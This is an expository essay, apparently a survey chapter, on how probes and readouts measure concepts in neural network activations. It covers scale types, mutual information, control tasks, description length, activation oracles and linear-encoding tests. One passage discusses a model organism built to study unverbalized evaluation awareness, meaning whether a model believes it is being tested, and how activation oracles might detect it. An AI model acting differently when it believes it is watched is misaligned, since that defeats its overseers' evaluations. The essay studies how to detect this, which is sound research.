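In the best arrangement, every embedding lies on a line along the scoring direction, because any component at right angles to it adds length without affecting a score. On that line, the sum of the squared scores is at least 1/N times the sum of the squared differences over all pairs. Items m ranks apart must differ by at least mγ, so the sum of squared differences is smallest when every neighbouring gap is exactly γ. The scores must also average zero, since otherwise shifting them all equally would reduce the sum of their squares.

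With 15 items, the trained embeddings came close to a line, and positions along their main direction correlated with rank at 0.96. Singh measured this at the point in training when the network did best on distant pairs, and both its accuracy and the line deteriorated afterwards. The spacing was less regular than the order, with items in the middle bunched together and those at the ends further out. Singh attributes this to the end items having only one neighbour each, but the optimisation problem in the proposition already includes that fact and its solution is still evenly spaced, so the stretched ends depart from the theory. For five items and a margin of 1, the evenly spaced scores −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 have a squared length of 10, and moving the ends out to −3 and 3 doubles it.

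Even equal steps wouldn't have supported an interval claim, because the hidden ranking had an order but no distances for the gaps to represent. Equal spacing would have come from requiring the same margin for every pair, just as the equal gaps in Rizza's preference ranking came from the procedure for assigning numbers. To show that gaps carry information, one needs to test a concept whose gaps are known to be unequal and find that the network's spacing follows them.

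Singh also looked for ordered lines in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. Positions along one of the leading directions correlated with rank at about 0.81 for the digits 0 to 9 and 0.41 for the months. He tested an affine readout by leaving out one item at a time, which here is a whole class. Leaving items out matters because a readout with over a thousand weights could match any numbers if it were fitted to all ten digits at once. For the digits, R² dropped below zero in some middle layers, apparently because the activation for 0 lies far from the others.

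### Do statistics have to respect scale types?

Stevens argued that a scale's type determines which statistics researchers may compute. He allowed means and standard deviations for interval scales but not for ordinal ones, where he said to use medians and ranks. If he is right, much of the probing literature breaks this rule by averaging scores.

Lord (1953), in *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*, replied with a story. A retired professor sells two-digit football numbers from a machine. The numbers only identify players, so their scale is nominal. The first-year students complain that theirs are too low, and a statistician computes the averages despite the professor's protests. All the numbers in the machine average 54.3 with a standard deviation of 16, and the 1,600 that the first-years bought average 50.3. That is 10 standard errors below the machine's average. By an inequality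 that holds for any population, the chance of a deviation that large is below 1 per cent, so somebody has evidently tampered with the machine. The statistician remarks that numbers behave the same way wherever they come from.

The arithmetic and the conclusion are both sound. *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers* (Zand Scholten and Borsboom, 2009) points out that the conclusion is about the machine, not the players. The numbers are a nominal scale for identifying players, but their average measures the machine's bias, which the paper argues has an interval scale. The same numbers can therefore measure different things on different types of scale, so Lord's story doesn't refute Stevens.

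Hand traces much of the dispute to the difference between measuring to represent and measuring to predict. A company that blocks a chatbot's answer whenever a harmful-content probe's score exceeds 0.8 is predicting. It needs to know what share of harmful answers get through and what share of harmless ones it blocks. Both rates stay the same if the scores and the threshold are recoded together, so asking the company to establish a scale type would be pointless.

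Mayo-Wilson's position lies between Lord's and Stevens's. He imagines an executive who asks employees to rate their satisfaction with the company's policy on sexual harassment from 1 to 7. Men average 3.2 and women 2.1, and the difference is significant on a standard test. The executive may conclude, without any measurement theory, that men and women answered differently. But she presumably wants to know about their attitudes, or whether women are likely to leave, and for that she needs a premise that connects the ratings to what she wants to know. The premise could be that the ratings are a permissible scale for satisfaction, in which case the validity rule applies. Evidence that the ratings predict departures would also be enough.

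A significance test can likewise establish that the truth probe's average score rose more on medicine than on sport after fine-tuning. To conclude that fine-tuning changed the model's representation of medical truth more, a researcher has to rule out the recodings that reverse the comparison. The researcher could instead make a more modest claim, following Mayo-Wilson's remark that recall rates would matter in their own right if they predicted something important. Suppose the probe's probabilities are calibrated, so that about 70 per cent of the statements scored 0.70 are true, and likewise for other scores. A rise from 0.50 to 0.70 then means 20 more true statements in every hundred, and a rise from 0.90 to 0.98 means 8 more. Comparing these rises is meaningful, but it shows only how often statements with those scores are true and doesn't measure an amount of truth inside the network.

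## The case for any learned function, with its complexity counted

Every limit on the readout class leaves some concepts unreadable. Affine readouts miss an exclusive-or of two variables, and quadratic readouts miss an exclusive-or of three. A researcher who only wants to know what information the activations hold has no obvious reason to accept these limits. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that this researcher should always use the most accurate probe available, however complex it is.

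Their argument uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much the activation h reduces uncertainty about the concept z:

I(z; h) = H(z) − H(z | h)

The entropy H(z) is the average number of bits it takes to state the concept's value, and H(z | h) is the average number still needed by someone who knows the activation. Computing H(z | h) requires the true probability of each value given each activation, which nobody has. A probe supplies its own probabilities q(z | h) instead. Its cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ q(z | h), equals H(z | h) plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. That divergence is never negative, so

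I(z; h) ≥ H(z) − cross-entropy of the probe.

Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and the probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the tightest bound. For the exclusive-or of two ±1 coordinates, H(z) is 1 bit. On the same activations, the best affine probe gives a bound of 0 bits and a quadratic probe gives a bound of 1 bit. For English parts of speech, H(z) is 3.61 bits. The best probe that Pimentel and colleagues trained on BERT, an early language model from Google, had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits, so they estimate that BERT's activations hold at least 3.38 bits of information about part of speech.

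Earlier researchers asked whether an accurate probe finds structure in the activations or merely learns the task. Pimentel and colleagues argue that the two are the same, because a probe can only learn to predict parts of speech from information the activations contain.

### What an unlimited readout can't tell apart

Suppose that N, the part of the network up to the layer of interest, gives a different activation for every text. Pimentel and colleagues consider this almost certain for BERT if one ignores rounding, because there are countably many texts and a continuum of possible activations. Under this assumption, N has an inverse on the activations it produces. For any function k that predicts the concept from the text, the readout k(N⁻¹(h)) makes the same predictions from the activation h. Conversely, for any readout f, f(N(text)) makes the same predictions from the text. The best possible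 score is therefore the same whether the concept is predicted from the text or from the activation.

So an unlimited readout can find the same information in the activations as in the raw text. The proof doesn't depend on training, so the readout scores just as well on a network with random weights if that network also gives different texts different activations. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe provides insights about language but none about the network. Unrestricted nonlinear alignment maps, which match activations to the variables of a hypothesised algorithm, raise a similar problem.

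One would expect this from measurement theory, although Pimentel and colleagues don't mention it. If a readout can be any function, it can undo any one-to-one recoding of the activations, just as a nominal scale allows any one-to-one recoding of its numbers. Only facts about which inputs share an activation stay true under every such recoding. Unlimited readouts therefore can't distinguish between lossless networks, in which no two inputs share an activation.

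Imperfect probes affected Pimentel and colleagues' own experiment. In 11 languages, they compared BERT's activations with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of its sentence. BERT's activations should contain at least as much information about parts of speech, because one could in principle recover the word from them and look up its fastText vector. Yet BERT's estimated gain over fastText was negative in six languages, including −0.13 bits in Turkish, even though they trained 50 neural networks for each estimate and kept the best. They blame the limited training data. The estimates thus partly reflect how hard the information is to extract, which mutual information should not depend on. Pimentel and colleagues end by urging researchers to define ease of extraction more rigorously.

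### Comparing with random labels

One way to account for a probe's power is to see how well it learns something that the network can't have represented. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, did this for parts of speech in ELMo, another early language model. In their control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can only learn these tags by memorising them word by word. They define

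selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network gains 0.1 points over the affine probe on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones. Its slightly better accuracy is therefore no reason to think it found something in ELMo that the affine probe missed. The last row shows that a small nonlinear probe can be fairly selective. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain probes, didn't consistently improve selectivity.

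High selectivity is evidence that a probe does more than memorise labels for words. The researcher must still choose what to randomise, since word identity isn't always the relevant shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when transplanted. Early positions in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore gives every activation at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model.

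Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalises probes for memorising, although knowing a language also involves memorising words. A lookup table with no trained weights would do almost perfectly on the control task. The language model used as a probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also had low selectivity, though the paper's other tests had suggested that it was more selective than its rivals. It reached 74.5 per cent on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. The activations may be partly responsible for the high score on random tags, since a probe must identify a word to predict its random tag, and activations often make that easy.

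This complicates comparisons between layers. Affine probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. Probes can therefore be more selective on one layer because words are harder to identify from it, even if it doesn't represent parts of speech any better.

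### Paying for the probe in bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, charge the probe for its complexity directly. They imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She can use a probe to compress them, but Bob then needs the probe too. The description length is

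L = bits for the probe − Σ log₂ p(zᵢ | hᵢ),

where the sum runs over the examples and p is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label.

Voita and Titov estimate L in two ways. In the variational code, each weight has a probability distribution instead of one exact value. The number of bits needed to send the probe is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution after training and a prior distribution agreed in advance. A weight that can vary without harming the predictions needs little precision, so it adds few bits. In the online code, Alice sends no weights. She sends a small first block of labels uncompressed, and she and the receiver train the same probe on it. She then uses that probe to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far before each later block, so the code is shorter when the probe learns from few examples.

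The table gives Voita and Titov's results for ELMo, using the variational code and a probe with two hidden layers. In layer 0, each word has the same activation in every sentence.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 |

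Sending the tags without any probe would take about 5,100 kilobits. At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the code for the random tags was 64 per cent longer. Of ten probe designs tested at this layer, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten gave shorter description lengths for the real ones. The online code gave similar results.

Description length also mostly distinguishes trained from untrained networks, which mutual information can't do. At layer 1, the code for a larger set of part-of-speech tags took 209 kilobits with the trained network and 273 with random weights above layer 0. Coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, was an exception at layer 2. There the variational code was slightly shorter for the untrained network (54.3 kilobits against 56.8), although the online code was shorter for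 the trained one (55 against 65).

Description length depends on which functions Alice and Bob have agreed to use. Suppose an activation has 8,192 coordinates, each independently +1 or −1, and the concept is whether two particular coordinates agree. Sending the labels for 1,000 inputs directly takes 1,000 bits, and an affine probe saves nothing. If Alice and Bob have agreed to use products of two coordinates, Alice only has to tell Bob which of about 33.6 million pairs to multiply. This takes 25 bits, and Bob can then work out every label.

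If someone rotates the activations and adjusts the next layer's weights to compensate, the network behaves as before, but the product of two coordinates becomes a product of two weighted sums, with 16,384 weights in all. At 10 bits per weight, the probe takes 163,840 bits, so Alice would use fewer bits by sending the 1,000 labels directly. With a million labels, sending the probe would again take fewer bits.

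Description length therefore supports claims such as "these labels take fewer bits to send given layer 1 than given layer 2", for a particular dataset and code. The researcher still has to choose the amount of data and either a prior or a training method, and these choices can make the result depend on coordinates again. Voita and Titov's prior favours probes that ignore many of their inputs, and for real tags at layer 0 the trained probe kept 406 of the 1,024 coordinates. A rotation could spread the same information over all of them.

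*Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) uses a closely related score, the Bayesian evidence, which is the probability that a probe family assigns to the labels, averaged over the prior on its weights. The paper uses this score to choose the probe complexity separately for each set of activations, so that each is judged with the probe that suits it best.

*Pareto Probing* (2020) plots the accuracy of many probes against their complexity, instead of choosing one level of complexity. For each layer, it keeps the probes that no other probe beats on both measures, and these form a curve. If one layer's curve is higher everywhere, that layer is better however one weighs accuracy against simplicity. If the curves cross, the paper compares the areas under them, which requires the researcher to set a maximum complexity. Suppose layer A allows 90 per cent accuracy at every complexity, while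 layer B allows 80 per cent at complexity 1 and 96 per cent from 2 upwards. If we add up the accuracies at each level, A scores higher with a maximum of 2, by 180 to 176, but B scores higher with a maximum of 3, by 272 to 270. The researcher must also decide how to measure complexity.

### Information that a class can use

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), Xu, Zhao and colleagues make the readout class part of the definition of information. For a class V of functions that return probabilities, the usable information from h to z is

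I_V(h → z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z | h),

where H_V(z | h) is the lowest cross-entropy that any function in V can achieve from the activation, and H_V(z) is the lowest that V can achieve without it. If V contains all functions, this is ordinary mutual information.

Their main example is an encrypted message. It contains all the information in the original, but a reader who can't break the code learns nothing from it. Decryption makes the information usable. Processing can never increase ordinary mutual information, but it can increase usable information, and a measure of a network's layers should capture that increase. In the exclusive-or example, affine readouts get 0 bits of usable information from the two coordinates and 1 bit from the next layer's two hidden units. Quadratic readouts get 1 bit in both cases.

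R² is a special case. If the functions in V predict a number with a normal distribution whose variance is fixed at ½ and whose mean is a linear function of h plus a constant, usable information equals R² times the variance of the number. The constant is needed because Xu and colleagues require V to include functions that ignore the activation and always return any one prediction that V allows, which a linear function without a constant can't do.

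Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. For linear readouts with bounded weights and data, Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. The bound is looser for richer classes of readouts because they can fit noise more easily.

Usable information measures how much better a user restricted to the functions in V can predict the concept with the activation than without it. The researcher still chooses V, but the choice no longer has to be arbitrary. If the question is what the next layer's hidden units can read in one step, V should be the set of affine functions. If a company wants to know what its monitoring software could detect, V should contain every function that software can run.

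Choosing V also determines which activations count as equivalent. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, show that two networks can count as different under a restricted class and identical under a more flexible one. They point out that common measures of similarity between networks already depend on such a choice. A measure based on linear regression ignores any invertible linear change of coordinates, while one based on Procrustes analysis, which aligns two sets of points by rotating them, ignores only rotations and reflections. Lee and Kondor start with the changes of coordinates that a network can undo and derive a readout class from them. Almudévar and Ortega's argument also allows one to choose the class first and then find out which differences between networks it ignores.

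*Conditional probing* (2021) adds a baseline b, such as the word without its context. It measures the information about the concept z that the activation h adds to the baseline, which is H_V(z | b) − H_V(z | b, h). This helps when the concept is easy to predict from the baseline alone, as parts of speech are from words.

### How often nonlinear probes find more

In practice, the extra power of a nonlinear probe often makes little difference. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compares linear probes with probes that have one hidden layer, on small sequence models. In models trained with labels for content, the nonlinear probe was slightly better, scoring 0.969 against the linear probe's 0.961 for a transformer and 0.852 against 0.804 for a Mamba model. In models trained with labels for size, it was generally worse, scoring 0.525 against 0.560 in one layer and 0.517 against 0.572 in the next.

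In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) mainly studied function vectors, which make a language model perform a task when added to its activations. Nadaf also tested whether the unmodified activations already contained the answers. The test used three decoders on each of 72 combinations of task and model, covering 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's first letter, and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

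The logit lens applies the model's own output head to an earlier layer and needs no training. The tuned lens rescales and shifts each coordinate so that the activation looks more like one from the final layer, then applies the same head. A third decoder is a neural network with 1,024 hidden units, trained on the correct answers. A decoder succeeds if, at its best layer, the correct token is among its top ten guesses at least 10 per cent of the time. The neural network must also beat an identical network trained on shuffled answers by 5 percentage points.

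| Decoders that succeed | Combinations of task and model |
|---|---|
| Logit lens, whatever the others do | 61 |
| Tuned lens but not logit lens | 1 |
| Neural network only | 5 |
| None | 5 |

The neural network thus added 5 combinations out of 72, or 7 per cent. But it passed its own test in only 26 of the 72, and it failed in 41 of the 61 that the logit lens could read. For plurals in the base version of Gemma, the logit lens had the correct token in its top ten 80 per cent of the time and the neural network never did. This is probably because Nadaf tested the network on words left out of its training. The plural of a new noun is usually a token that the network was never trained to predict, whereas the model's output head has weights for every token. A flexible class of functions may contain an excellent readout, but fewer than 100 training words aren't enough to find it.

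The 5 extra successes are also weak evidence of nonlinear encoding. Nadaf didn't train an affine probe on the same answers, so the neural network may have succeeded because it was trained for the task, not because it is nonlinear. The tuned lens doesn't settle this, since it can't mix coordinates and isn't trained on the answers. The clearest success was on first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma, where the neural network reached 91 per cent, its control 35 and the logit lens 8. The weakest was on converting words to capitals in the base Mistral, where the network reached 25 per cent and its control 18. Function vectors don't work there, so that case isn't one of the five gaps between steering and decoding that Nadaf says the network closes. The fifth gap is first letters in the instruction-tuned Llama, which the table counts under the tuned lens.

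Three of the five combinations that no decoder could read involve the colours of objects. The answers include only about eight colours, so a network can do well on a top-ten test by listing them all, whatever the activation. The network trained on shuffled colours scored between 88 and 99 per cent across the six models. In the instruction-tuned Mistral it scored 98.5 per cent, so the real network would have needed 103.5 per cent to pass. Nadaf treats these failures as the strongest evidence that the answers can't be decoded, but the shuffled network's scores left the real network little or no room to do better.

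### Readouts that answer in words

The most flexible readouts are language models. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations in ordinary language. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study, or of the model it was fine-tuned from, with a small set of extra trained weights. Researchers insert the activations at placeholder positions in the oracle's prompt and add a question. In tests, the oracles could handle types of questions absent from their training, and matched or beat earlier methods on benchmarks for auditing models.

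*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes the standard training recipe, which combines question-and-answer conversations from LatentQA, an earlier system of the same kind, with yes-or-no classification tasks and predicting the text before or after a given series of activations. The paper's version uses activations from several layers and positions and adds them to the oracle more strongly. In a related system, Patchscopes, the model explains its own activations without further training (*Understanding AI from the Inside* covers it alongside LatentQA). Another, the activation difference lens, describes how a fine-tuned model differs from the original.

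An affine readout can clearly contribute little of its own, but an oracle contains most of the knowledge in the model it reads. Suppose an oracle receives an activation from a text about France and answers "Paris" when asked for the country's capital. The activation may contain the capital, or it may contain only "France" and the oracle supplies the capital. The answer may also be a guess that doesn't depend on the activation.

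Guessing is the easiest of these to detect. We can insert an activation from a text about Italy and see whether the answer changes to "Rome". In terms of conditional probing, the question alone is the baseline, and we measure how much the activation adds. But this doesn't show where the capital came from, since an oracle that decodes "Italy" from the activation and has the capital stored in its own weights would also answer "Rome". To test that, we need a fact stored only in the model under study, such as an invented capital that we train into the model after copying the oracle from it.

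*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) has a suitable design for this. Its model organism is a model that researchers deliberately gave a property in order to study it. The oracle is a copy of the base model, so its own weights contain no information about what the organism's training added. The question for the oracle is "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?"

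Even here, the oracle could recover the prompt from the activation and infer from the text whether it looks like a test. This is a real possibility because the oracle was trained to predict nearby text. Pimentel and colleagues' theorem implies that it is possible in principle if the activation preserves the whole text. A good control is to give the oracle activations from the base model and the organism for the same prompt. If its answers differ, the text can't explain the difference. A second baseline is a language model that answers the same question from the prompt.

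*Building Better Activation Oracles* lists hallucinations, vagueness and a lack of verifiable faithfulness among the problems of current oracles. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* documents the opposite problem to hallucination, in which fine-tuned oracles have blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is therefore poor evidence that the activation lacks it. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) tested four oracles and found that the confidence they stated in words was a poor guide to whether they were right.

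### What type of scale is a sentence on?

Stevens's types classify numbers, not sentences. The nearest type is nominal, in which two things get the same name exactly when they are equivalent. Free descriptions don't meet this condition. An oracle may output "a text about a doctor" for an activation and later "a passage on a physician" for the same one, and it may output "a text about a person" for two very different activations. Sorting the descriptions into categories can produce a nominal scale, but the person or model that sorts them then becomes part of the readout.

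Sentences have a partial order, because some imply others. For example, "the text mentions a robin" implies "the text mentions a bird". An ordinal scale ranks every pair, but neither "the text mentions a bird" nor "the text mentions something red" implies the other. We can still ask which claims about descriptions stay true under a recoding that preserves their meaning, such as an accurate translation into French. If the description of A implies the description of B, it still does after translation. But translation may change which description is longer, so we shouldn't take longer descriptions as a sign of richer activations.

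Some sentences contain measurements. If an oracle's output gives a person's birth year as 1902, the year is on the calendar's interval scale, just as it would be if an affine readout had returned it. If the output describes three reviews as slightly, fairly and very positive, those words rank the reviews but don't give the distances between them.

Researchers can also turn an oracle's answer into a number. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* subtracts the oracle's score for the word "deployment" from its score for "evaluation", then averages this difference over both orders of the words in the question. Suppose the difference is 1.4 when "evaluation" comes last and 0.2 when it comes first. The average is 0.8. Averaging removes the effect of word order if naming a word last always adds the same amount to its score. It doesn't remove a general preference for the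 word "evaluation", which would raise the difference in both orders. An average difference of zero therefore needn't mean that the model under study is undecided.

The number 0.8 is on an absolute scale as a description of the oracle, because it is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the oracle gives the two words, but it may not even be ordinal as a measure of what the other model believes. A rise from 0.8 to 1.6 between two layers could mean that the belief became stronger, or that the oracle is better at reading activations from the second layer. To justify a claim about order, researchers would need to compare activations from the same layer in cases where they have independent reason to think one belief is stronger.

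## Does a good linear fit show that a concept is linearly encoded?

Many researchers trust an affine readout because such a readout can do little computation of its own. But the network has already done a great deal of nonlinear computation before the readout is applied, possibly without learning the concept. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore separate two claims that are often both called "linear representation". A concept has a linear readout if a weighted sum of the activations, plus a constant, gives its value. It has a linear encoding, in their strong sense, if the activations are mostly an affine function of the concept.

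Under Lee and colleagues' proposed definition, a good affine readout is enough to show that a network represents a concept linearly. They treat whether the network uses what the readout finds as a separate question. Kutluozen and colleagues object that a network with random weights can satisfy this definition.

### Why random features are enough

The result behind this objection comes from a method for saving computing time. In *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, Rahimi and Recht passed data through a fixed set of random nonlinear functions and fitted only a linear readout to the results. On a regression problem with 18,000 census records, the method used 500 of these functions and reached an error of 5 per cent in 36 seconds, while a standard nonlinear method took 13 minutes and had an error of 9 per cent.

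Suppose the input x is a single number, such as the horizontal position of a dolphin, and each random feature is a wave, cos(ax + b), with a and b drawn at random. No single wave equals x, but a weighted sum of enough waves can follow almost any smooth curve over a bounded range, including a straight line. Kutluozen and colleagues' proof covers any concept z that one can write as an average over all possible random features:

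z(x) = E[β(ω) ψ(x; ω)]

Here ψ(x; ω) is the feature with random settings ω, and β(ω) is its weight. A network with d random features contains d random draws from this average. If the readout weights each one by β(ω)/d, it returns

(1/d) Σ β(ωᵢ) ψ(x; ωᵢ),

which estimates z(x) much as an opinion poll estimates a national average. If no feature is larger than K and β² averages at most R², the expected squared error is at most K²R²/d. With K = 1 and R = 3, for example, 900 features bring it down to 0.01. *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks*, by the same two researchers, extends the guarantee to classifiers whose weights come from n training examples. Their loss exceeds the best possible loss by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n + 1/√d.

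So the power that critics of large probes worry about can come from the network instead. But R depends on the concept. If z is a complicated function of the input, R is large and the theorem may require far more features than any network has. We therefore can't use the theorem to determine whether 768 coordinates are enough to read a dolphin's position from a picture.

### Predicting the activations from the concept

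Kutluozen and colleagues call the strong kind of encoding a linear world model. Let z be a list of concepts, rescaled so that they are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The activations always split into

h = Wz + μ + ε,

where μ is a constant and the residual ε is uncorrelated with z. The network has a linear world model with residual level σ² if the variance of ε, summed over all coordinates, is at most σ² times the variance of Wz. If σ² is 0, the activations are an exact affine image of the concepts. "World model" often suggests much more than this, but the definition concerns only how much of the variance is linear in the chosen concepts.

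Their first test is reverse predictivity, which they took from neuroscience. Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, compared image models with recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. The best models explained about half of the variance in the neurons' responses, yet many of the models' units were unpredictable from the neurons. Predictions between two monkeys were about equally good in both directions. For concepts, the corresponding score is

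R²(reverse) = 1 − E‖h − Ŵz − μ̂‖² / E‖h − E[h]‖²,

where Ŵ and μ̂ are the best-fitting weights and constants and ‖·‖² adds up the squares of the coordinates. The score is the share of the activations' total variance that a linear function of the concepts explains.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is the sentiment of a text, with variance 1, plus noise with variance 0.01. The second has variance 100 and depends only on the text's length, which is unrelated to its sentiment. The best affine readout uses the first coordinate and predicts sentiment with an R² of 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Predicting the activation from sentiment explains 1 unit of a total variance of 101.01, so the reverse R² is about 0.0099. In general, r independent concepts can't explain more variance than the r directions in which the activations vary most. Kutluozen and colleagues call the share of total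 variance in those r directions the ceiling, and also report reverse R² as a fraction of it.

Reverse R² can be low even when the activation contains no unrelated information such as length. Suppose a concept z is −1, 0 or 1 equally often and the activation is (z, 10z²). The concept determines the activation, and the first coordinate equals z, but reverse R² is only 0.03 because z² is uncorrelated with z. Curvature ends up in the residual, so a concept laid out along a curve can fail the test.

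The second test, spectral concentration, takes the r directions of greatest variance, rescales each to variance 1, and averages the share of each that is linear in the concepts. In the sentiment example, r is 1 and the leading direction is text length, so the score is 0.

The third test is to train a readout in one condition and apply it unchanged in another. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, uses a similar test. It calls a feature weakly decodable if a probe works on new data of the same kind, and strongly decodable if the same probe also works after someone changes the parts of the input that the feature depends on. Kutluozen and colleagues instead change a picture's visual style, which is unrelated to the concept. The robot test can detect a probe whose output doesn't change correctly with the feature, while the style test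 can detect a probe that relies on something other than the concept.

### Three networks with the same readout score

Kutluozen and colleagues first applied the tests to small networks for which they knew the answer. The concepts were the two coordinates of a random point in a square, which the networks received as 256 random waves. They trained two networks to output the point through a linear readout, one with weight decay, and left a third with its random weights. The table gives results for networks 1,024 units wide.

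| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.9935 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.7841 |
| Random weights | 1.000 | about 0.2 |

Forward R², the ordinary score for predicting the concept, is the same for all three. For the random network, it was already close to 1 at a width of about 100. The activations of the network trained with weight decay lay almost exactly on a plane, although the network was clearly nonlinear. In the random network, they formed a saddle.

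The other tests separated the networks less well at this width. Spectral concentration was 0.71 for the random network and 1.000 for the one trained with weight decay. The transfer test fitted readouts to points near the centre of the square and scored them on points further out. Wide random networks came close to the trained ones on this test.

This is an easy case for random features because every input depends smoothly on only two numbers. It proves that a perfect linear readout can come from an untrained network, but not that this happens often.

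The gap between the two trained networks suggests a reason to doubt reverse R², because both had learned the task equally well. Kutluozen and colleagues explain that reading a point from a low-variance direction takes large readout weights, which weight decay penalises, so training moves the point into high-variance directions. Reverse R² therefore depends on the training penalty as well as on what the network has learned.

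### Pretrained vision models

For realistic models, they built SVG-World, 10,000 cartoon scenes each drawn in an underwater style and a Western style. Every scene contains four people and two animals, whose positions give 12 numbers to read. They also used CelebA, which contains celebrity photographs labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, and some standard sets of simple images. The table compares pretrained models with randomly initialised copies of the same architecture, and each cell gives the pretrained score first. CLIP is trained to match pictures with captions.

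| Images and model | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVG-World, DINOv3 | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 |
| SVG-World, CLIP | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 |
| CelebA, DINOv3 | 0.39 / 0.07 | 0.17 / 0.07 | 0.28 / 0.07 | 0.15 / 0.02 |
| dSprites (flat shapes), DINOv3 | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 | 0.08 / 0.41 |
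| 3D Shapes (one solid object), DINOv3 | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 | 0.26 / 0.24 |

On SVG-World and CelebA, pretraining raises every score, but the pretrained models still score far below a linear world model. Kutluozen and colleagues place them between the two extremes. Models with random weights also do worse than pretrained ones at forward prediction on SVG-World, so the random-features effect with 768 coordinates explains only part of the readout's success there.

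On the simple images, reverse R² gives the opposite ranking. An untrained DINOv3 scores 0.61 on dSprites and the pretrained one 0.09, even though the concepts can be read much better from the pretrained one. When a picture shows one object on a plain background, the object's position and colour account for much of the variance in the pixels, and an untrained network largely preserves this variance. The raw pixels of 3D Shapes already have a reverse R² of 0.84.

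The same pixel baseline weakens the SVG-World result. SVG-World pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels have a forward R² of 0.995 and a reverse R² of 0.17, and reach 0.42 of their ceiling. By these measures, the pixels encode the positions about as linearly as DINOv3 does. Pretraining clearly preserves something that random layers scramble, but the scores don't show that it makes the encoding of positions more linear than it was in the picture.

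The transfer results are mixed. When a readout fitted to one style was used to predict positions in the other, its predictions correlated with the true positions at 0.46 for DINOv3 and 0.10 for its random copy. For CLIP the correlations were 0.34 and 0.31, so the pretrained network had hardly any advantage.

### Small variance, large effect

A defender of linear readouts can reply that variance is the wrong thing to measure. The theorem by Saurez and colleagues about what a weighted sum can read has no condition on variance. In the sentiment example, the next layer can put a weight of 5 on the first coordinate and almost none on the second. Sentiment would then dominate what that layer computes, even though it accounts for 1 per cent of the variance.

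GPT-2 Small comes close to this extreme. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, found that two of the 768 directions in its final activations hold 90 per cent of the variance. Removing all variation along those two directions, while keeping their averages, did not worsen the model's predictions on a sample passage. Quemy also pushed the activations by a fixed distance along different directions and measured the change in output probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The average divergence was 0.12 for the eight directions of greatest variance and 0.56 for eight random directions. Directions chosen for their effect on the output gave 6.0, but a large value was expected there, so the comparison with random directions is more informative.

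In another of Quemy's experiments, keeping only the 32 directions of greatest variance raised GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 29 to 269. Keeping 32 directions chosen for their influence on the output scores still raised it to 236, so most of the damage comes from keeping so few directions rather than from how they are chosen. All six language models that Quemy tested needed 70 to 90 per cent of their directions to stay within 5 per cent of their normal perplexity.

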